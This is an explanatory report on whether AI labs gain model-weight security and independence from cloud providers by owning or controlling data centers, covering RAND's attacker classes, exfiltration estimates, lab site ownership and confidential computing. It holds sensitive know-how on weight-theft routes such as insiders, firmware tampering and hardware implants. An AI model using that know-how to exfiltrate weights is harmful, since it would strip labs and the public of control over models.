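# Whether owning data centers makes AI labs more secure and less dependent on cloud providers

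## What is being protected, and what does it mean to own a data center?

A data center is a building or campus that houses many computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. AI labs are the companies that train frontier models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They train their models in data centers and run them there for customers. Several of these labs started out renting all their computing from a hyperscaler, a very large general cloud provider (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud). Some now lease, design or build their own sites.

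Running its own data center might make a lab's models harder or easier for a hostile state to steal. The lab might also need its old cloud partners less, though it will still buy chips, power and much else from other suppliers. Both effects depend on which parts of the data center the lab owns, because it can own some and not others, and only some provide access to the model.

### The file a thief wants

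Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Running a model means doing a long calculation with those numbers and the user's text, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the lab's knowledge.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, explains why the weights file deserves more protection than a lab's other secrets. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the design that the weights fit into, which the file itself may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words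 or pieces of words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

For a lab whose model is stolen, losing money may matter less than losing control of the model. Thiergart (2025) made this argument in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, on the grounds that a thief can strip out the safety training that the lab added before release and that the lab no longer decides who uses the model or for what.

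A data center does much less to protect a lab's secrets other than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, distinguishes stolen files from stolen ideas. Someone who steals the weights has a working model at once, while a stolen idea, such as a better training method, helps someone who already has chips and engineers to build future models. Weights are large files that a lab can choose to keep in a few places, but ideas are in people's heads, in documents and in short stretches of code, and someone can pass them on in a conversation.

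The size of a file of model weights is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of about one terabyte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for a model whose weights anyone may download, and hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) lists a four-bit format for the weights, or half a byte each. That comes to roughly 1.4 terabytes.

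A file of that size, 1.4 terabytes, fits on a single pocket-sized drive. A network connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry it out in about 19 minutes, but if the site let out only 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 140 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such an egress limit, which is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a physical cap of this kind among its controls.

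### A data center, layer by layer

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) divides a data center into the supporting infrastructure, the hardware, and the computing that the hardware provides. A finer division is more useful for studying the theft of model weights, because different people can access the weights at each layer.

Land and power are the bottom layer. The landowner and the electricity company can shut a site down, but their ordinary work doesn't bring them near the weights. RAND lists ways to attack from outside the fence, such as wiretaps on communication lines and side-channel attacks, which infer data from signals the equipment leaks, including radio emissions. The experts RAND consulted disagreed a good deal about how practical side-channel attacks are.

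The building comes next, with its cooling, cabling and doors. According to Pilz and Heim, a large site typically has fences, biometric scanners, cameras and round-the-clock guards. Builders and maintenance firms are allowed past these defenses and could leave a device behind. To address this risk, RAND calls for monitoring the whole supply chain, including for air conditioners, from its middle level of protection upward.

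Site staff get even closer to the machines. Machines fail constantly in a large cluster, and a technician who replaces parts has good reason to open a server or plug something into it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Encrypting the drives protects data on a stolen drive, but it does little for a running machine, because an ordinary chip has to hold the weights in readable form to compute with them.

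Another layer is the chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs them. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can be very hard for software above it to detect. The people with access to this layer may work for the chip designer, the server manufacturer or the shipping company and may never visit the site. Tampering with hardware or software before it reaches the site is called a supply-chain attack. One defense is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data even while using it. This is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading the data. A chip can also supply attestation, a signed proof of which firmware and software it is running, which the lab can check before releasing any secrets to the machine.

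The layer above the chips is the software that assigns work to machines. It controls which programs run where and who may start them, and without confidential computing its administrators can usually read the memory of the programs it manages. Of all the layers a lab might leave to someone else, this one probably offers the most direct access to the weights.

The last part is the model itself, together with the lab's own researchers and engineers. RAND's experts disagreed about how many of them should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, where the data center can't protect them. Customers normally see only the model's output, but with enough of it they can train an imitation.

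An insider is anyone with legitimate access who helps an attacker. At most sites, that could be someone employed by the lab, a cloud provider, a landlord or a contractor.

### From renting to owning

The most familiar arrangement is renting cloud instances. The lab gets machines, often virtual ones (a virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one), and the provider runs everything underneath. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* makes the provider responsible for securing the building, the network hardware and the host machines, and the customer responsible for its own operating systems, applications, network settings and data. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, also makes the provider responsible for the host operating system. Under every kind of contract, the customer remains responsible for accounts and access,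 so the provider's physical security doesn't protect a lab that is careless with passwords.

A cloud provider may also build a whole campus for one lab. Pilz and Heim's scheme has no separate category for this, and in 2023 they still described data centers used only for AI training as uncommon. As the only tenant, the lab no longer shares machines with other customers, and it may get a say in the design. But the provider can still own the chips, employ the technicians and run the software that assigns work, so in terms of access to the weights, a dedicated campus can be much closer to ordinary cloud than it appears.

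In colocation, several companies keep their own machines in one building that a landlord runs. The landlord supplies power, cooling, connectivity and guards, and sometimes does part of the hardware maintenance. Pilz and Heim distinguish retail colocation, where a customer rents rack space in a shared room, from wholesale, where it rents a floor or an entire building. A lab that leases a whole building and fills it with its own machines is an extreme case of wholesale colocation. The landlord then has no other tenants to let in, and the lab can negotiate who may enter.

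Full title means that the lab owns both the building and the machines. The lab doesn't have to build the data center itself, because some construction firms sell finished ones. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies, such as Fluidstack, Lambda and Nscale, that build or rent out computing mainly for AI. They can play different roles in these arrangements, as the landlord in one deal and the cloud provider in another.

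The table gives the usual division of control. Contracts vary, and the middle rows vary most.

| Arrangement | Land, power supply and building | Site staff | Chips and servers | Software that assigns work | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud instances | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider; lab inside its own instances | Lab |
| Provider's campus for one lab | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, or split by contract | Lab |
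| Colocation | Landlord | Landlord; lab's technicians for its own racks | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Leased building, lab's machines | Landlord, within the lease | Landlord or lab, by contract | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Full title | Lab | Lab or its contractor | Lab | Lab | Lab |

Even the bottom row slightly overstates how much the lab controls. The electricity generally comes from a utility, and the chip company writes most of the firmware, no matter who bought the chips. Microsoft tells customers that in their own data center they "own the whole stack". They are responsible for securing all of it, but other companies made parts of it.

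A lab can also own a data center without controlling it, and vice versa. It might own a site but pay a contractor to staff and run it, in which case the contractor's employees have the access that a cloud provider's employees had before. Or it might own neither the building nor the chips but have a lease that lets it install its own software on bare machines and keep the landlord's administrators out. In this report, an *owned site* is one to which the lab holds title, and a *lab-controlled site* is one where the lab decides which machines and software run, whoever owns the building or the chips. Control matters far more for preventing theft, while title matters more when a landlord or lender wants to take the building back.

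### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether a site is secure depends on who is attacking it. For its 2024 study, the usual reference on these threats, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in 9 categories. Four of the categories are mostly digital: running unauthorized code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual routes into data or networks (the wiretaps and side channels above), physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which ranges from bribery and extortion to placing a spy among the job candidates. RAND found real-world examples for the vast majority of the 38. The weaker entries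 rest on close analogies or on the word of experts who said the cases were secret.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined a security level to counter each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the five classes.

| Attacker class | Rough upper limit of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
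|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or one insider with less money but real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
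| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 |

The wording of the claims gets weaker as the attackers get stronger. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. An SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading state groups, the kind that the top countries can each run more than 100 times a year. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as their top priorities. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so evidence that a site would hold against ordinary state espionage is fairly weak evidence that it would hold against a state that had made this one lab its priority.

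Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 requires no physical protection beyond that of a cloud provider's ordinary data center. By SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and it warns that labs may have to change how data centers are set up. SL5 requires labs to keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users, and to supervise everyone who enters. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At these upper levels, a lab might need control of the site, since a tenant in an ordinary cloud can hardly rebuild the data center.

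RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. Her estimate was informal and is now well over a year old, and she noted that the labs do not publish which level they have reached.

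The upper levels also rest more on expert judgment than on measurement. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A level covers every route by which an attacker might reach the weights, including laptops and staff, so a building does not have a level on its own. RAND states that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent fences can therefore still lose its weights if an attacker finds a forgotten second copy.

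### Security and independence

*Security* here means how unlikely a given attacker is to get the weights. A claim that a lab is "more secure" has to specify the attacker, because moving to a new site could lower the chance that a foreign intelligence service gets them while raising the chance that a dishonest electrician does.

RAND's feasibility scores describe single operations, but it points out that the odds of success grow with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With made-up figures of 2% and 20 attempts, that is about 33%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and defenders both learn, but a site that stops almost every attack can still lose its weights to an attacker who keeps trying.

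*Independence* concerns the lab's partners, most of whom have no wish to steal anything. It depends on what a partner can withhold (machines, electricity, credit), what it can observe (how much computing the lab uses, and when), what it can dictate (prices, exclusivity, which products the lab may sell where), and how long the lab would take to replace it. A supplier that can stop deliveries has far more power over a lab that would need three years to replace it than over one that would need a few days.

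Security and independence are easy to confuse because a single fact often affects both. If a provider's administrators can read a machine's memory, that is a security problem, since a spy might recruit one of them. It also limits the lab's independence, since the provider might read the memory itself. But one can improve without the other. Good confidential computing in a rented cloud could hide much of a lab's data from the provider, which would still be free to raise its prices. A lab that moves to its own data center may depend less on the provider but become less secure if it hires guards in a hurry.

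## Which AI labs own or control their sites in 2026?

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to own an operating data center, although the press often describes them as building their own. Other companies own the buildings and usually operate them, while the lab signs a long lease and has a large say in what goes inside. Google, Meta and xAI own far more of the data centers they use, though they also lease some.

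This section looks at who holds title to each site, who runs the building, who owns the chips and who chose the design. Announcements usually identify the title holder but tend to be vague about who owns the chips, so some of what follows is inference.

### OpenAI

OpenAI tried to become an owner of data centers in 2025. That January it announced Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers, with the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank as the other main partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI employees then searched the country for sites that could each support between 800 megawatts and 1.2 gigawatts. (Data centers are measured by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Executives also discussed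 turning Stargate into a separate company that would build the sites and lease them to OpenAI, which would still have left OpenAI a tenant.

OpenAI dropped the plan because of borrowing costs. It calculated that it would pay a significant premium to raise the money on its own, and lenders offered significantly better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI and Oracle then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity across several American sites, reportedly sharing the risk of cost overruns. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's later deals fit it well.

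The clearest case is a 1-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, which OpenAI hoped would be the first data center it built itself. SoftBank wanted to develop and own it outright. OpenAI negotiated with SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, in September and October 2025, and the companies announced a compromise on January 9, 2026. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and operates the campus, and OpenAI controls the design. OpenAI and SoftBank also invested $500 million each in SB Energy. That makes OpenAI an investor in its landlord, but Tom's Hardware describes the project itself as SoftBank's property.

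OpenAI's design rights at Milam County cover how the chips are grouped and connected, the cooling, the rack layout and the power equipment. Those choices largely determine which machines the building can hold. It is less clear who will own the machines. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was still buying its Nvidia chips indirectly, through cloud partners such as Microsoft and Oracle. Design rights also help a lab less after the site opens, when SB Energy's staff will be in the building, mostly without OpenAI's designers.

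OpenAI has less control at Abilene, Texas, the flagship Stargate site. Crusoe, a data center developer, built the campus, and Oracle leases and operates it, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus*. OpenAI (2025) said, when announcing five more Stargate sites, that Abilene was already running on Oracle's cloud and that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June. OpenAI is therefore a cloud customer there. Tom's Hardware credits OpenAI with design authority over every campus it occupies, but that may be too strong for a site that runs on Oracle's cloud. OpenAI doesn't control the neighboring land either. In 2025 it listed a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the campus, but Microsoft took the expansion next door.

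OpenAI nevertheless calls Abilene "our first campus" in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). The phrase is natural for a company that trains its models there, but it could easily mislead readers about who owns the site.

Companies other than OpenAI are also leading development at most of the other Stargate sites. Oracle is developing those in Shackelford County, Texas, and Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and is working with the developer Vantage on one in Wisconsin. SoftBank has broken ground in Lordstown, Ohio. The developer Related Digital leads the project near Ann Arbor, Michigan, according to Construction Owners' *OpenAI plans $7B data center near Ann Arbor*.

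The largest lease came in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at PORTS-Pike, a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy is developing partly on private land and partly on land controlled by the US Department of Energy. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, and the first 800 megawatts is expected in 2028. The site will hold only Nvidia equipment, so OpenAI can't install other chips there, including those it is designing with Broadcom. Nvidia is working with OpenAI on design, testing and commissioning, and will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. These terms don't settle who will own the chips, but they show that OpenAI shares control over the machines at its biggest planned site with Nvidia.

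#### Project Camellia

OpenAI's Camellia, a campus planned for Effingham County, Georgia, is the project closest to real ownership. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it was designing and developing the site itself. It is also contracting directly with the utility, Georgia Power, for 3.2 gigawatts, arriving in phases between 2028 and 2032. Spiess reports in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia* that the power agreement runs for 25 years. At Abilene and Milam County, by contrast, another company leads the development.

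But OpenAI also said it still had to work out financing and the "operating model", and w.media reported that the company had not yet chosen a finance and development partner. If that partner provides most of the money, OpenAI could end up as Camellia's designer and tenant, as it is in Milam County.

The history of the land doesn't establish whether OpenAI owns or controls its Effingham County site. In July the site belonged to the Effingham County Industrial Development Authority, a public body that bought it in 2006. Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* reports that a 2016 agreement made two private companies, Broe Real Estate Group and OmniTRAX, the exclusive master developer of nearly 2,600 acres there, with power to sign contracts for the authority. The first planning application named another company, Octans GA LLC, as the data center's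 developer.

The tax arrangements are weak evidence that OpenAI owns the site, because companies with long leases sometimes pay property tax too. The authority approved a 50% cut in OpenAI's property tax for 15 years and still expects the company to become the county's largest taxpayer (Van Brimmer, *OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia's coast*, 2026). By late October, a group of plaintiffs was asking a judge to void the land deal, alleging that the authority had broken open-meetings and public-records laws (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). Even if OpenAI has acquired the land, its title is in dispute.

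The county commissioners approved the site plan in November, but the project needs more approvals before construction, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). At the end of 2026, Camellia has a power contract and an approved site plan but no data center.

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI published promises to the communities around its sites, including one to pay the full cost of electricity and grid upgrades. It also promised to give up the non-disclosure agreements that had angered people in Effingham County, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* describes the promises as applying to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates.

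That wording refers to campuses OpenAI hopes to own, although it might suggest that OpenAI already had some. Tom's Hardware wrote early in 2026 that OpenAI didn't own any data centers, and none of the deals described here had changed that by November. Read literally, the pledge wouldn't cover PORTS-Pike, which SB Energy will own and operate, although OpenAI made separate promises to residents there. Camellia might be the first campus to qualify.

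### Anthropic

Anthropic began by renting all its computing from cloud providers and has moved in stages toward leasing data centers. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack, a neocloud. Early in 2026 it hired data center managers with experience at Google and elsewhere, and The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* reported that it planned to start "leasing its own data centers", meaning that it would use buildings someone else owned. By June the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totaling over 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026).

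Anthropic named the plan Anthropic Direct in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it made public on October 26, 2026. The plan is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also compete with it. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases computing from them.

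Other accounts give Anthropic a bigger role than being the only customer of a cloud campus, which is all that summary could mean on its own. The Star, citing The Information, reported in June that Anthropic planned to manage the sites as well as lease them. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, describes a move to dedicated data centers and "directly leased chips". newmoney's *Anthropic*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report, describes chips that Anthropic will control, in buildings that follow its specifications.

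One detail in the prospectus favors this second reading. According to newmoney, Anthropic warns investors that it has separate agreements with data center builders, chip-leasing companies and electricity suppliers, and that some payments may fall due before the sites are working. A company that rents finished computing avoids this problem because its provider coordinates the suppliers. Most likely, partners will run the buildings and Anthropic will run the machines, but the accounts don't establish who will employ the technicians who open the servers.

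River Bend, a data center campus under construction in Louisiana for Anthropic, involves several other companies. Hut 8, which has a background in bitcoin mining, is developing it and has issued $3.25 billion in bonds to pay for construction. Fluidstack leases the campus on Anthropic's behalf, so Anthropic isn't the direct tenant. Google guarantees the leases on the sites that will house its TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Hut 8 plans to hand over the first hall in spring 2027, and the site should eventually supply about 245 megawatts.

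The chips at River Bend have a different owner from the building. Big Sky, an investment vehicle under the private capital firm Apollo, agreed in June 2026 to buy about 875,000 TPUs for River Bend and three other sites, with backing from the chip company Broadcom. According to newmoney, Anthropic will lease the chips for about $7.2 billion a year and may buy them after five years for just $95. Five years of rent comes to $36 billion, or about $41,000 per chip. Because the final price is so low, the lease is effectively a purchase on credit. Big Sky holds title for now, but it has little reason to take the chips back if Anthropic keeps paying.

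Building leases last much longer and don't necessarily work this way. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on company filings, capefearadvisors reports that Anthropic has committed to a 20-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky from the developer TeraWulf. Over a lease that long, Anthropic could own several generations of chips while still renting the building that houses them.

In August 2026, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure together with Anthropic and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Theseus will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will jointly own Theseus and together supply most of the equity for each project. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, points out that the announcement included no sites, sums or dates.

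Dina also describes the Theseus sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone. The announcement promises purpose-built facilities, but it calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which normally means the main tenant and leaves room for others. Whether Theseus is allowed to let another company into the same building depends on the leases.

Anthropic still gets much of its computing from cloud providers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the computing deals named in the prospectus, and the TPU leases that Broadcom arranged make up only about a fifth of the total by value. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda will provide most of the rest. Some of these providers are tenants themselves. For example, either side can cancel most of the Lambda deal if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time.

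### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to a hyperscaler, so it hardly has to choose between a cloud provider and its own site. Google owns data centers around the world, has been developing its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2013 and writes the software that assigns work to them. It also plans to build a $17 billion data center in Wyoming. But some of its chips are in other companies' buildings. Dina reports that Google now guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will never own, under an arrangement through which Anthropic leases TPU capacity.

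Meta built its own data centers for its social networks long before it trained large AI models, and it owns much of what it uses. It also leases heavily, and according to Dina, it has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet, so they don't count among its recorded debts. Meta can borrow far more easily than OpenAI could in 2025, so weak credit can't be the only reason AI companies lease. Leasing also keeps a company's recorded debt lower and leaves the landlord with part of the risk if demand falls.

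xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models at Colossus and Colossus II, two large computing clusters. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's own prospectus, in which the company describes training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting part of both clusters to Anthropic. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses there, according to Forlini, though this doesn't establish who holds title to the buildings. xAI is thus the clearest case of a lab with its own machines, and it has become a cloud provider to a rival.

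### What the labs control

Most of the sites described as a lab's own are therefore leased, or will be when they open. Since 2025, however, the labs have gained more say over what goes inside the buildings, especially their design. OpenAI has announced design rights at Milam County and is designing Camellia, and developers are building to Anthropic's specifications. There is much less information about who will control the machines, including who will install the operating software, hold the administrator passwords and employ the technicians.

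River Bend will probably count as a lab-controlled site when it opens, because Anthropic is leasing the chips and is expected to control them. Abilene probably doesn't count, since Oracle operates it as part of its cloud. Milam County and PORTS-Pike could count if SB Energy and its partners provide OpenAI with bare machines rather than a finished computing service.

Anthropic also has its own software that divides its work among chips at different providers. This makes it easier to move work between providers, but a rented cloud still isn't lab-controlled, because the provider runs the host machines.

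Little of the new capacity was running by the end of 2026. Some of the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom came online during the year, but River Bend should open in 2027, and PORTS-Pike and Camellia in 2028 at the earliest. So OpenAI and Anthropic probably still keep most of the working copies of their weights on machines that other companies manage.

The table lists the four facts for each main site or arrangement. "Unclear" means the announcements and news reports give no firm answer.

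| Site or arrangement | Who holds title to the building | Who runs the building | Who owns the chips | Who chose the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Abilene, Texas | Not OpenAI; Crusoe built it and Oracle leases it | Oracle | Probably Oracle | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SB Energy | Unclear | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy, partly on federal land | SB Energy | Unclear; all Nvidia equipment | OpenAI and Nvidia both take part |
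| OpenAI: Camellia, Georgia | Not yet built; title to the land unclear | Undecided | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8; Fluidstack leases it for Anthropic | Unclear; probably a partner | Big Sky, until Anthropic buys them | Built to Anthropic's specifications |
| Anthropic: Theseus sites | Theseus, which Macquarie's funds and GIC own | Theseus | Unclear | Purpose-built for Anthropic |
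| Anthropic: capacity at Colossus and Colossus II | Unclear | Probably SpaceX | SpaceX | Probably SpaceX |
| Google: its own sites | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Meta: its own sites | Meta; landlords at its leased sites | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta |
| xAI: Colossus and Colossus II | Unclear | Probably SpaceX | SpaceX, at least for the chips it rents out | Probably SpaceX |

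## How well does a hyperscaler's environment protect model weights?

Hyperscalers probably still manage many of the machines that hold OpenAI's and Anthropic's weights. The argument for leaving the weights there is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have defended very large computing systems against states for much longer than any independent AI lab has. They have also built hardware that is meant to keep their own staff from accessing customers' data. But a state that breaks into a hyperscaler can reach many customers at once, and states have broken into Microsoft's cloud.

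### Keeping the provider's own staff out

A cloud provider's administrators can usually read a tenant's memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Amazon redesigned its servers to prevent its own employees from doing this. According to AWS (2024), the resulting Nitro System underlies every type of machine that its main computing service has launched since the start of 2018.

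Nitro has three parts. Separate circuit boards handle storage, networking and overall control, so this work no longer runs on the main processor beside the customer's programs. A security chip checks the firmware when the server starts and guards it against unauthorized changes. The third part is a stripped-down hypervisor. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes it as having no remote login and no command line, so administrators cannot type commands into it.

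Amazon's technicians still have to maintain the servers. AWS states that they can use only a limited set of commands, that the system logs each one, and that none of them gives access to customer data. Amazon admits that, because of these limits, its engineers sometimes can't diagnose a rare fault on the server where it happened and have to reproduce it on special hardware with the customer's help. This admission makes the claim somewhat more believable, because engineers with hidden access could have diagnosed the fault on the original server.

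Weights in use are held mostly in the memory of AI chips, so a promise that covered only ordinary processors would be of limited use to a lab. In 2024 Amazon extended its promise to its AI machines, saying that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access data that customers send to GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) or to Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips (quoted in AWSInsider, 2024).

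Outsiders can check some of this. Amazon has written the restrictions into its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and, according to Wilson, affirmed all the claims. In 2026 Amazon added a component that enforces the separation between virtual machines, along with a machine-checked mathematical proof about 330,000 lines long. Such a proof shows that the code matches its specification, provided the hardware underneath behaves as expected. It is strong evidence that one customer's virtual machine can't read another's, but much weaker evidence that data is safe from a tampered chip or a dishonest engineer who can approve new firmware.

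A lab can use the same tools to restrict its own employees' access. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that lock out the customer's administrators as well as Amazon's. A lab in Amazon's cloud can therefore reduce the number of people with access to its weights without designing the hardware itself.

But logging in to a server is only one kind of access. Cloud providers also have a control plane, the administrative interfaces used to shut down, copy or reconfigure a service, including its security policies. A person who can change the permissions for an encryption key might not need to log in to a server.

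### Scale and experience

The other hyperscalers have comparable hardware. Google, for example, puts its own Titan security chip in its servers to check their firmware at startup. Hyperscalers also offer key management services, which use an encryption key on the customer's behalf without handing it over. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes data centers with strict entry controls at both the perimeter and the door, and round-the-clock monitoring.

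A lab with enough money can buy guards, locks and key servers for its own site, but experience is probably harder to buy. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, argues that global cloud companies deal with problems that an operator of a few thousand servers never encounters. She cites a Google Cloud report in which attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, down from 32 in earlier data. In a test by the security company Orca, attackers used Amazon access keys left exposed on a public website within two minutes. Responding that fast requires a large team working around the clock, and a hyperscaler can spread the cost over millions of customers.

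Brackett also notes that neoclouds do not yet have long records of security and reliability. She worries that a shortage of AI chips could push customers to take whatever computing is available and overlook security. For a lab in a hurry, the realistic alternative to a hyperscaler may therefore be a less experienced provider, at least for a few years.

It is hard to tell how much this experience helps providers defend against state attackers. Providers publish far more about how their defenses work than about how often those defenses fail, so the main public evidence comes from known failures.

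### Confidential computing, step by step

Amazon's central promise about Nitro is that none of its employees can get into the machine. Confidential computing is designed for a worse case, in which an attacker already controls everything on the machine except one protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. Even the machine's operating system can't read the enclave's memory. The weights have to be readable somewhere, because methods for computing on encrypted data are still too immature for large models.

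Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model this way on a cloud provider's machines. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, now calls itself Irregular.) "Inference" means running a finished model for users, as opposed to training it. The design works as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the finished weights and uploads them. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because a separate key service holds the key.
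2. The provider's machine starts an enclave and loads a small program into it, whose only job is to load a model and run it. The program contains no secrets, so the lab and the provider can both inspect its code. It can communicate with the rest of the machine only through one narrow channel.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and of the software that started it, then signs the result. This signed document is the attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the enclave can read.
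4. The enclave sends the attestation to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those the lab has approved. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The provider's machine passes the message along but can't read it.
5. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

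The model weights are encrypted in storage, so a thief who copies the file can't read it without the key. The key service releases the key only to a program with the expected fingerprint, and altering the program changes that fingerprint.

The enclave also has to include the AI chips, since they do most of the calculation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's two recent generations of chips. Software in the protected virtual machine and the GPU's firmware set up a shared key, which is then used to encrypt all data traveling between the processor and the GPU. The GPU switches off its debugging connections. It also blocks tenant data from the small management computer that technicians use to control a server remotely, which would otherwise give attackers easy access. The newer Blackwell chips also encrypt data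 moving between the eight GPUs of one server, which the older Hopper chips leave unencrypted.

This encryption slows the machine slightly. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises performance of up to 98% of normal. In Nvidia's own tests on a 397-billion-parameter model, output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of users and the length of their prompts. In the worst case, a lab would need about 8% more GPUs for the same output. That is a significant expense for a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing, but it is probably less than the cost of most other ways of protecting weights from the provider.

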